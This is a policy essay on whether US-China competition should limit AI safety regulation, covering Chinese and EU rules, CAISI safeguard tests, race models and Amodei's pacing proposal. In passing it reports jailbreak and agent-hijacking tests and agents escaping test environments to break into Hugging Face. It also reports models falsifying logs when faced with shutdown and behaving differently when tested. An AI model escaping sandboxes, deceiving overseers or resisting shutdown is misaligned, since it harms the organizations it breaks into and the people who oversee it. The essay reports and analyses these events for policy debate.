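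In April 2026, ten Chinese institutions led by the industry ministry issued final measures on AI ethics reviews. Of the rules discussed here, these are the most likely to slow frontier research, but they have received little attention in the American debate. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees that review projects before work begins, and some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. An organization can send its reviews to an outside service center, but the same center can't carry out both reviews of one project. A slow committee would delay research as well as product launches, but a company's own committee might approve every project quickly. According to AI Safety in China, the effect will probably depend on standards that official institutes have yet to write.

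| Chinese rule | Status | Main concern | Likely effect on frontier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Binding since 2022 | Public opinion | Very small |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | Binding since 2023 | Content, data, social stability | Can delay public launches but exempts internal research |
| Labelling | Binding since 2025 | Deception | Very small |
| Ethics reviews | Final version issued in April 2026 | Research ethics | Could delay projects, depending on how strict the committees are |
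| AI companions | Binding since July 2026 | Children, emotional dependence | Very small |
| Governance Framework 3.0 | Voluntary, September 2026 | All risks, including loss of control | None unless companies choose to follow it |
| Agent safety standard | In drafting | Agents that act improperly | Unknown until the text exists |

Even if Beijing added catastrophic risk to its licensing requirements, it might struggle to do the testing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agencies with authority over AI lack the specialized staff to evaluate frontier models. No American institution is clearly responsible for this testing either.

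### How well do safeguards on Chinese models work?

CAISI also tested how Z.ai's GLM-5.2 responds to people who want to misuse it. The testers first made 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or evading security software. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, without stating a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of them at any point in up to 300 messages per task. An attacker might therefore get help by not mentioning a malicious purpose.

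GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. This shows that its safeguard is weak. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but it did not grade whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show that they would have helped a terrorist.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models.

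The comparison with American models is slightly uneven. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra protection, but tested the American models with their developers' filters in place. Z.ai's own service might block more. But anyone can download GLM-5.2, so a careful attacker would run it without filters, as CAISI did, and could also remove the model's tendency to refuse. The same is true of any open-weight model, including American ones.

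In tests, UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. CNA reports that K3 also got past the barriers of a UK AISI test environment in the summer of 2026, much as American models had escaped from theirs.

Weak safeguards can help the people defending computer systems. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2 for the analysis because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. A safeguard that can't distinguish investigators from criminals also limits the help investigators get.

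These results show that China's regulation leaves out much of what American safety bills try to prevent. They don't show that China fails to enforce its rules, which mainly test for content that the government considers harmful to the public. A working exploit for an American web browser isn't an obvious example of such content. A supporter of the competition argument could still fairly say that a Chinese developer spends less effort on preventing severe misuse than its American rivals do.

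### What do Chinese laboratories publish about safety?

Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on safeguards, agent security or cyber ability, so CAISI could not compare its findings in those areas with the company's own. Other developers have published more. According to AI Safety in China, Alibaba, for example, has described how it aligns its models, attacks them to find weaknesses and screens their output.

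The most ambitious work comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. In 2025 it published a framework with Concordia AI for monitoring and managing risks from frontier systems, along with the results of its own tests. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* likens this work to the best practice elsewhere. The article is more critical of Chinese companies. None of those that signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them by the time it was published, and DeepSeek was absent from a later round of commitments. Companies in other countries also had a patchy record of meeting the Seoul commitments.

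Chinese academics publish a lot about severe risks. Concordia AI counted more than 700 technical safety papers by Chinese authors between April 2023 and November 2025. In one, researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten frontier models in situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some falsified logs when faced with shutdown. But a university can publish such a finding without any developer changing its product, so the number of papers is better evidence of interest in the subject than of the safety of Chinese models.

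The companies may be starting to respond. In autumn 2026, AI Safety in China (2026) reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that ByteDance had set up a safety department, and that Kimi had limited its help with cyber offense. Nobody has yet repeated CAISI's tests to see how much difference the change to Kimi made.

### Has fear of falling behind softened China's rules?

Chinese regulators have often published a strict draft and then a milder final text. The April 2023 draft on generative AI required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, but the final Measures required only that they take effective steps to improve it. ChatGPT had made Chinese developers look slow a few months earlier, and officials may have wanted to help them.

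According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's leaders became more confident after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. They invited AI pioneers to high-level Communist Party meetings and promised to create and improve AI laws. If China loosened its rules in 2023 because it feared falling behind, this new confidence should have led it to tighten them.

The rules from 2026 only partly fit that expectation. The CAC narrowed its regulation on AI companions between the draft and the final text, exempting tutoring bots and office assistants. It also dropped a requirement that a human take over when a user was in danger, and added the word "promotion" to a chapter title. But it made the protections for children stricter. The measures on ethics reviews also became firmer. The draft required ethics committees only "where conditions permit", and the final text removed that phrase.

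According to Concordia AI, the companion rule was softened because industry would have found the original hard to follow at scale. That difficulty would have existed even without competition from the United States.

China's lack of a general AI law is better evidence of reluctance to regulate. In 2023, its cabinet announced that it would prepare one for the legislature's standing committee. Several groups of scholars then published their own drafts. One draft, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, would have required developers to assess and explain the safety risks of their products. The government later replaced the promise of a specific law in its plans with vaguer wording, and it has not enacted any of the drafts.

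Zhang Linghan, who led one of the drafting groups, argues that the approach is evolving rather than stalling. According to AI Safety in China, she sees a move toward updating many existing laws, such as the road safety law, instead of rushing to pass a single new one. Two state media articles in April 2026 were more negative, arguing that "conditions are not ripe" for a national AI law and that it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a very similar argument in 2024 when it called California's SB 1047 premature.

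China is still considering a broader AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into such legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. That spring, scholars at Nanjing University had proposed a "basic law" that would leave the details to later regulations. At 13 pages, it was less than half the length of earlier drafts.

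The rivalry is clearest in how Chinese officials and newspapers respond to American proposals for caution. When the heads of several American companies called for slower AI development in September 2026, China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The newspapers warned in these editorials that safety rules would help America, much as American opponents of regulation warn that they would help China. Both arguments make it harder for officials to support a strict rule at home when the other country also wants it.

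Fear of falling behind has probably made Chinese rules somewhat lighter, but the evidence is circumstantial. The published reasons for lighter rules are that strict ones would be impractical or quickly out of date, and Chinese officials don't have to explain their decisions as fully as an American governor does in a veto message.

### Is Beijing pursuing the same goal as American developers?

China's goals for AI affect how its developers would use an American delay. If China mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals, a delay of a few weeks in American frontier development matters less than it would if China were trying to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

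In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Chinese policy partly supports this view. Since early 2026, the government has pushed to bring AI into every industry. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reported that many Chinese companies at the Shanghai AI conference that July seemed more concerned with making AI cheaper to run than with building the most powerful models.

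Chinese leaders have also said that they don't want an uncontrolled race. Ding Xuexiang, the country's top science and technology official, told the Davos conference in January 2025 that China "will not engage in reckless international competition", according to AI Safety in China. He compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate on a highway. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control". That quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI chose encouraging statements for the collection, so it doesn't show how often Chinese leaders say the opposite.

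The other reading starts from what the companies want. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. The news report it cites has a weaker headline, in which Alibaba's chief executive calls artificial general intelligence the company's primary objective. That is still the goal OpenAI has had since it began.

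The focus on cheap models may also just reflect the chip shortage. If the shortage ended, some of the companies that talked in Shanghai about efficiency might start training the largest models they could afford.

Both readings can be true, because a government may care most about spreading AI through the economy while companies on its territory try to build the most advanced systems. The competition argument requires only that the companies are trying. Beijing's goal matters more for how much help they would get. So far, there is much stronger evidence that several Chinese laboratories would like to build superintelligence than that the state is directing a race to it.

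### Why the European Union postponed part of its AI Act

The European Union passed the most comprehensive AI law of any major economy in 2024 and delayed a large part of it two years later. Axios reported in May 2026 that the European Parliament had agreed to water down and delay the rules, "to the advantage of the U.S." The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

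The Omnibus postpones the duties on "high-risk" uses. Companies that use AI for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring now have until December 2027 instead of August 2026, and makers of products such as medical devices have until August 2028 instead of August 2027. The Omnibus also adds a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery, starting in December 2026.

When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late and that some national governments hadn't appointed the bodies that would enforce the law. A broader argument, about competitiveness, drew on a 2024 report for the Commission by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, who argued that overlapping regulation was holding back European technology companies.

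On AI, Draghi mainly compared Europe with the United States. He noted that about 70% of foundation models, the general models on which other products run, had come from there since 2017. He discussed China more as a competitor in electric cars and clean energy. In Paris in February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen rejected the idea that Europe was late to a race in which the United States and China were ahead. In these texts, Europe is trying to catch up with both countries, but in AI mostly with the United States.

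Washington also applied pressure directly. In his Paris speech, JD Vance told European leaders that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Axios reports that Europe wants access to the most advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos. A government that fears losing access to such models has a reason to soften its rules, even if it has no hope of overtaking the companies that make them. Most of the documented pressure to weaken the AI Act was American, though no official text specifies how much Washington and Beijing each contributed to the weakening.

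The duties most similar to those in the American safety bills stayed in force. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test the model, protect it against theft, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

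These duties apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, including American and Chinese ones. They also cover open-weight models above the threshold. The law therefore disadvantages domestic developers less than critics of regulation often suggest, although a Chinese company that ignored it would be harder to punish. The law also exempts research before a model reaches the market, as China's Interim Measures do. So far, European governments under competitive pressure have postponed rules on everyday uses of AI but kept those on catastrophic risk.

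### Britain's missing frontier AI bill

Britain, by contrast, has no dedicated law for frontier models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government promised to seek legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The government's September 2026 *Artificial intelligence update* listed no such bill.

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align themselves with the Trump administration, and worried that it could make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final statement of the Paris summit, a non-binding appeal for open, inclusive and ethical AI. China signed it, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. The British government gave other reasons for refusing, saying that the statement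 did too little to address national security and lacked practical detail on global governance.

Britain has few frontier developers to protect from Chinese competition. Its best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, and a British law would mostly bind American firms. Concern about investment and the US government's reaction therefore explains the delay better than fear of China does.

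Pressure for a law has grown since. On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. For now, UK AISI can ask developers to let it test their models but has no legal power to require it.

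## Does a lead gained by regulating less make a country safer?

European governments softened their AI rules mostly for economic reasons. American opponents of regulation more often cite national security, so their case depends on the third premise of the competition argument, which is that a shorter lead would do more harm than the rules would prevent.

### What a lead could buy

The most ambitious case for a lead is that once AI systems do most AI research, even a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the view's best-known defenders, wrote in 2024 that a lead of "mere months could be decisive".

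The leader would then use its systems to develop weapons. Aschenbrenner and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, have suggested that these could include cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, swarms of autonomous drones, and much better missile defenses. Missile defense may matter most, because nuclear deterrence works only if some missiles would get through. A government that could stop all of them could threaten its rivals without fearing retaliation.

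It matters who would have this power. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in 2025 that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could use AI surveillance to make a totalitarian government impossible to overthrow. If that government might last for centuries, avoiding even a small chance of it is worth considerable risk. Some supporters of regulation share this fear. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, and his company has backed safety bills. Rendall and colleagues also take the danger seriously, but point out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in America.

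A more modest argument for seeking a lead is that the leading country can shape global standards. Abiri reports that in 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned that China's ruling party might overtake the United States and write the rules for AI itself. Countries tend to copy the practices of whoever supplies their technology. But the European Union has hardly any frontier developers, and its AI Act still binds American and Chinese companies that sell there. A government with a large market and a finished law can therefore have influence without a technical lead, but other countries can't adopt its safety rules if it hasn't written any.

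Aschenbrenner's most persuasive point, at least for people who fear AI itself, is that a lead leaves room for caution later. If American developers are eight months ahead when AI becomes truly dangerous, they could spend six of those months on safety work and still finish first, which they couldn't do if they were level with their rivals. He thought Washington could then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting international safety rules.

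This plan works only if somebody uses the lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would do what people want. They also think Aschenbrenner assumes too much about China, which would have to refrain from attacking while it fell behind and then either accept American terms or be disarmed without intolerable losses. A company that wanted to slow down might also worry about its American competitors. A law could solve that problem by making them all slow down together, but the competition argument is an argument against such laws.

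### How the size of a lead affects caution

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

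A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about *s* − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It will accept defeat if

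*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower to overtake it. Its safety level is Δ/*e*, capped at 1, so at full enmity (*e* = 1) its safety level equals its lead.

| Lead | Chance of disaster, full enmity | Chance of disaster, half enmity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |

In the model, a lead of 1 is just enough for a fully careful team to keep up with a reckless one. One way to convert a lead in months to this scale is to divide it by the number of months that full precautions would add. An eight-month lead is then 0.8 if full precautions would delay a developer by ten months, but only 0.1 if they would delay it by 80. Nobody knows which delay is closer to the truth.

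The table supports the case for a large lead, but only if the lead is in capability. In the model, a team that takes fewer precautions raises its score without becoming more capable, and it makes disaster more likely if it wins. Dropping a rule would therefore make the race safer only if the rule had been holding back research without reducing risk. That might be true of a useless paperwork requirement, but not of a test that catches dangerous models.

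Armstrong and colleagues don't include a government. The same arithmetic can show what would happen if a law forced the leader, but not the follower, to take full precautions. The follower would then win by choosing a safety level just below 1 − Δ. At full enmity, the results are:

| Lead | No law | Leader must take full precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Leader wins, 20% chance of disaster | Follower wins, about 80% |
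| 0.1 | Leader wins, 90% chance of disaster | Follower wins, about 10% |

When the lead is large, a very strict law for one side makes disaster more likely, because a much weaker team can win only by taking enormous risks. This is about the best support the model gives the competition argument. When the lead is small, the law prevents most disasters, because the follower needs to skip only a few precautions to win.

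The leader might still oppose the law in the second case. At full enmity, the law would eliminate the leader's 10% chance of success, and the leader would get nothing from the follower's success. At half enmity, it would welcome the law, which would raise its expected value from 0.2 to about 0.45. So two people who agree about the size of the lead and the danger of AI can disagree about a safety law because one thinks a Chinese success would be as bad as a catastrophe and the other thinks it would be half as bad.

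A milder law avoids the dilemma. A leader with a lead of 0.8 already chooses a safety level of 0.8, so a legal minimum at or below that level wouldn't make it lose the race. The reporting and planning duties in the main American bills are much closer to this kind of law than to one requiring full precautions.

Having more competitors can also raise the risk. If teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every team knows the others' capabilities, and enmity is full, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. This makes America's lead over China less reassuring, because the leading American developer's closest rival is usually another American company. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI both made exceptional advances in cyber ability. A company in that position may feel that it has only weeks to spare, even if its country is eight months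 ahead. A rule that bound all American developers equally would let them use some of the country's lead for safety without losing ground to each other.

In the model, disaster also becomes more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public. By this logic, government agencies that publish estimates of how far China lags may be making the race riskier. But the model leaves out war, which may be more likely when countries misjudge each other's strength.

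The model also omits copying and theft, which are two of the main ways a follower catches up. Its race has a single finish line, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, the second or tenth company to build a dangerous system might cause one too. In the model, precautions never make a product better, and teams can't sign agreements. The paper mentions other refinements, such as different levels of enmity and uncertainty about how safe a team is. Its percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't estimates of actual risk.

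### Abiri's three tests

Abiri thinks the competition argument fails on each of three points: a lasting lead, faster innovation and better security.

Abiri's evidence on the first comes largely from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On the voting website Arena, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, an exam that covers many academic subjects, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. America had about ten times as much AI computing power as China that year and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion. He concludes that even advantages this large don't produce a lasting lead, because computing gets cheaper, developers publish their methods, and researchers change jobs.

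These percentages exaggerate how much of the lead disappeared, since Epoch AI's estimate of the lag never fell below four months between 2023 and the end of 2025. American developers have lost each advantage fairly quickly, but they usually had a new one by then. Abiri is right that no single advance stays exclusive for long, but he goes too far in claiming that by the time a winner could use its advantage, "the field has already equalized".

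The value of a lead of several months depends on what a country wants to do with it. An intelligence agency might need only weeks to find and exploit flaws in a rival's networks. An army that wants new weapons has to design them, buy them and learn to use them, which can take years. A six-month lead could therefore be valuable in cyberspace but almost worthless for building ships, unless AI also greatly speeds up manufacturing.

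On the second test, the evidence from other industries mostly shows that good rules can encourage some innovation, which is less than Abiri claims. One of his better examples is drug approval, where the Food and Drug Administration's median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months since 2012. This is relevant to the worry that an "FDA for AI" would be slow, but it compares a slow regulator with a faster one, so it can't show that review is faster than no review. He also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors said that clear regulation would do the most to grow the market for digital assets such as cryptocurrency, which is weak evidence about AI developers.

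The third test is the most important, and Abiri divides it by time. His near-term concerns are cyberattacks and disinformation, such as the fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly pushed down share prices in May 2023. He argues that labels for synthetic media, audits of social media algorithms and legal liability for platforms would help, and that deregulation would remove them. He may well be right, and a rule for an American platform works even when the fake comes from a Chinese or Russian model. But these are mostly rules for media companies, and repealing them would hardly affect how fast anyone builds a frontier model, so they are a weak test of the competition argument.

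Abiri expects AI to help more people make biological weapons within a few years by giving them expert advice and solving their laboratory problems. An American safety rule can make the most capable models refuse to help, but it can't do the same for a Chinese open-weight model that reaches a similar level six months later with weaker safeguards. The rule would still delay that help by about six months, and its value depends partly on whether governments use the time, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to check what their customers order.

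For the long term, Abiri argues that a country should regulate first because nobody could recall a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) after its release. A supporter of the competition argument can respond that coming second to an authoritarian government might be irreversible too, if the first system to reach that level of capability determines the outcome. Abiri replies that such a government wouldn't need to come first, because it could take and modify a system that someone else built.

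That is a strong reply, but he supports it carelessly. He writes that the weights, or trained parameters, of Meta's Llama 3 "leaked within days", but the article he cites is from March 2023 and is about the leak of the original LLaMA. Meta released Llama 3's weights openly in 2024. The LLaMA leak shows that weights can get out, but not that a developer that tries hard to protect a model will fail, or that a thief would have enough chips to make full use of it.

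Abiri considers one other argument for speed, that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models to study them. He answers that they already have this access and still can't fix deception and other failures. He also points to biologists who paused some genetic experiments, agreed on containment levels at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, and then continued the work for decades without a documented public health accident. This is good evidence that a field of research can survive a pause. But the biologists had less to lose by waiting, because they weren't trying to beat a hostile country to a decisive weapon.

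Abiri shows that deregulation doesn't necessarily make a country safer, but not that it never could. He claims that early safety rules have "few downsides" if advanced AI never arrives, but this leaves out the case that worries his opponents, in which it does arrive and a slower country gets it second.

### Is the race an American story?

In his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks and governance of AI, concludes that people and organizations linked to the United States are almost entirely responsible for creating and promoting the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence and use it for lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues agree. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. The US government has also decided to let Nvidia sell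 H200 chips to China, which would be strange if it believed that the winner of such a race would dominate the world.

Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that China is in a contest for superintelligence and permanent dominance, not that Chinese and American companies compete for customers and benchmark scores, which they plainly do. He accepts, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI might at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

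One reply is that Chinese leaders talk about competition too. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping ordering China in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and a 2017 government plan set a goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Neither statement mentions superintelligence. But Abiri warns that Beijing debates its policies in private, so a secret race is still possible.

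China's intentions could change faster than its abilities. If its leaders became convinced that superintelligence was close, they could order companies to pool their scarce chips within months. An American official might therefore reasonably want a lead in advance, even while believing that China isn't racing today. But a highly publicized American race to superintelligence could itself convince Beijing. Washington therefore has a reason to pursue a lead carefully and to avoid announcing that the winner will take everything. The risk of provoking China isn't much of a reason to drop incident reports or safety plans, since China is unlikely to feel threatened by either.

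### The dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries three dangers for the United States: it might lose, it might provoke a war, and people might lose control of AI altogether.

They think war could start in several ways. Faster weapons leave less time to decide in a crisis, so governments might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system to launch missiles if its leaders were killed. Governments can't measure AI capability as easily as they can count missiles, so both sides might think they would win. A country that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might also attack first. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

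The paper also gives reasons to doubt the most dramatic version. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centers over software. The paper cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent. Supporters of a strong lead can also cite an older argument by the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, that a large imbalance of power keeps the peace because the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. His argument applies better to a lead that already exists than to the years in which one country is pulling away and the other is deciding whether to stop it.

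Regulation most directly addresses the danger of losing control of an AI system. A system might pursue a goal its developers didn't intend and resist correction because correction would interfere with that goal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. This forecast doesn't cover whether such systems would cause a catastrophe, and expert surveys are weak evidence about a technology that doesn't yet exist.

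The events of 2026 are better evidence, although they concern much weaker systems. AI agents left their test environments and entered other organizations' computer systems without permission, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. Rendall and colleagues take such incidents as evidence that some systems knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them when this helps them earn a reward.

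Some of the most serious of these incidents involved leading American developers, so being ahead of China didn't protect American organizations from them. They also happened during tests, before any customer had the models, so a law that covers only public releases would miss this kind of accident. The damage was far short of a catastrophe, though, and nobody has shown that a slower company would have avoided it. A Chinese model, Kimi K3, also got past the barriers of a British test environment that summer. If Chinese developers reach the same abilities and take fewer precautions, American rules will remove only part of the danger.

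This is also the best reply to Rendall and colleagues' main conclusion. They warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone, in which case American restraint doesn't make the world safe unless other countries are careful too. They answer that China isn't racing yet and that America can share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want a Soviet accident either. Sharing safety methods is riskier with AI, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful to a rival.

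Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement over the third premise. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4% but raises the chance that China gets superintelligence first by two percentage points. If a Chinese victory would be half as bad as the catastrophe, the rule does as much harm as good. If it would be just as bad, the rule does more harm than good. By this test, a rule that barely affects the lead is justified even if it reduces the risk of catastrophe very little, but a ban on training has to reduce that risk a great deal. People who say that any safety rule is too dangerous in a race treat these two cases alike.

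### Where safety protects the lead

Protecting model weights helps both to keep a lead and to improve safety. A thief who copies an American model's weights gets the result of the training run without paying for it, and can remove the model's safeguards. Abiri mentions a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI that exposed internal details of its AI development, though that isn't the same as losing a model. He also discusses *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which China steals an advanced American model and both countries then rush to scale up instead of adding safeguards.

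Good security slows engineers down, because fewer of them can handle the weights. If it slowed research by 5%, an American lead would shrink by 0.6 months a year. If a theft would wipe out an eight-month lead, the precautions would make up for this delay by reducing the yearly chance of a theft by 7.5 percentage points. In practice, a theft would erase only part of the lead, since the thief would also need chips and wouldn't get the team that built the model, so the reduction would have to be somewhat larger.

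A company left alone might spend too little on security, because it pays the whole cost while much of the harm from a theft falls on the rest of the country. This is a common reason to require something by law, and it gets stronger as the lead becomes more valuable. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to protect them against theft. Marc Andreessen wants to beat China while leaving open-source AI free of regulatory barriers. That position is harder to reconcile with guarding a lead, because a Chinese developer can download an American open-weight model the day it comes out.

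Tests for cyber misuse also serve both purposes. By measuring how well a model breaks into networks, a developer can learn when to add safeguards. The results also give the government an idea of what attackers will be able to do when Chinese open-weight models catch up. In cyber capabilities, that has recently taken four to seven months, which software companies can use to fix the flaws the model found. Without early tests, the government would learn about the threat at the same time as everyone else.

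The tests have limits because, as Rendall and colleagues note, advanced models can often recognize a test and sometimes behave differently as a result. The break-in at Hugging Face began during a test, so testers need secure environments as much as developers do. Safeguards can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when it turned to a Chinese model to investigate the break-in.

Public trust is harder to measure, and the surveys that the Heritage Foundation cites don't establish whether rules make people use AI more. Developers have a simpler reason to care about trust, which is that a serious accident could lead voters to demand much stricter rules than the ones companies oppose today. In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Casar and Sanders introduced their bill to halt advanced training. A halt like that would shrink American developers' lead far more than having to report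 incidents within 72 hours.

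## Can a country slow AI development without losing its lead?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a country can slow down, but only by as much as it is ahead. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) calls on AI companies to limit how fast they improve their models, which he calls "pacing". Companies would keep training models but take longer to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

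Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer by helping to build new models. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also made him worry that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

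In a passage that Qian quotes, he also wrote that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have", because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants to widen the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his methods, which are tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation.

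Slowing down without losing the lead would be hard, given Amodei's own estimate of that lead. In November he wrote that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The year or two of extra time he hopes to gain is longer than that. American developers could slow down for that long and stay ahead only if their lead grew or Chinese developers slowed down too.

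### The plan and the responses to it

Amodei proposes three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, an agreement that would need an exemption from antitrust law. The third step is coordination with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

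Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI, as Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Altman's only specific promise, to admit evaluators, needn't slow OpenAI down much.

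Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown plan and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft warned against restricting open-weight models, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was responding to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the company winning the race set everyone's pace.

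Amodei answered part of that objection on 30 November by asking for legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes laws on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and pacing, along with a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety research.

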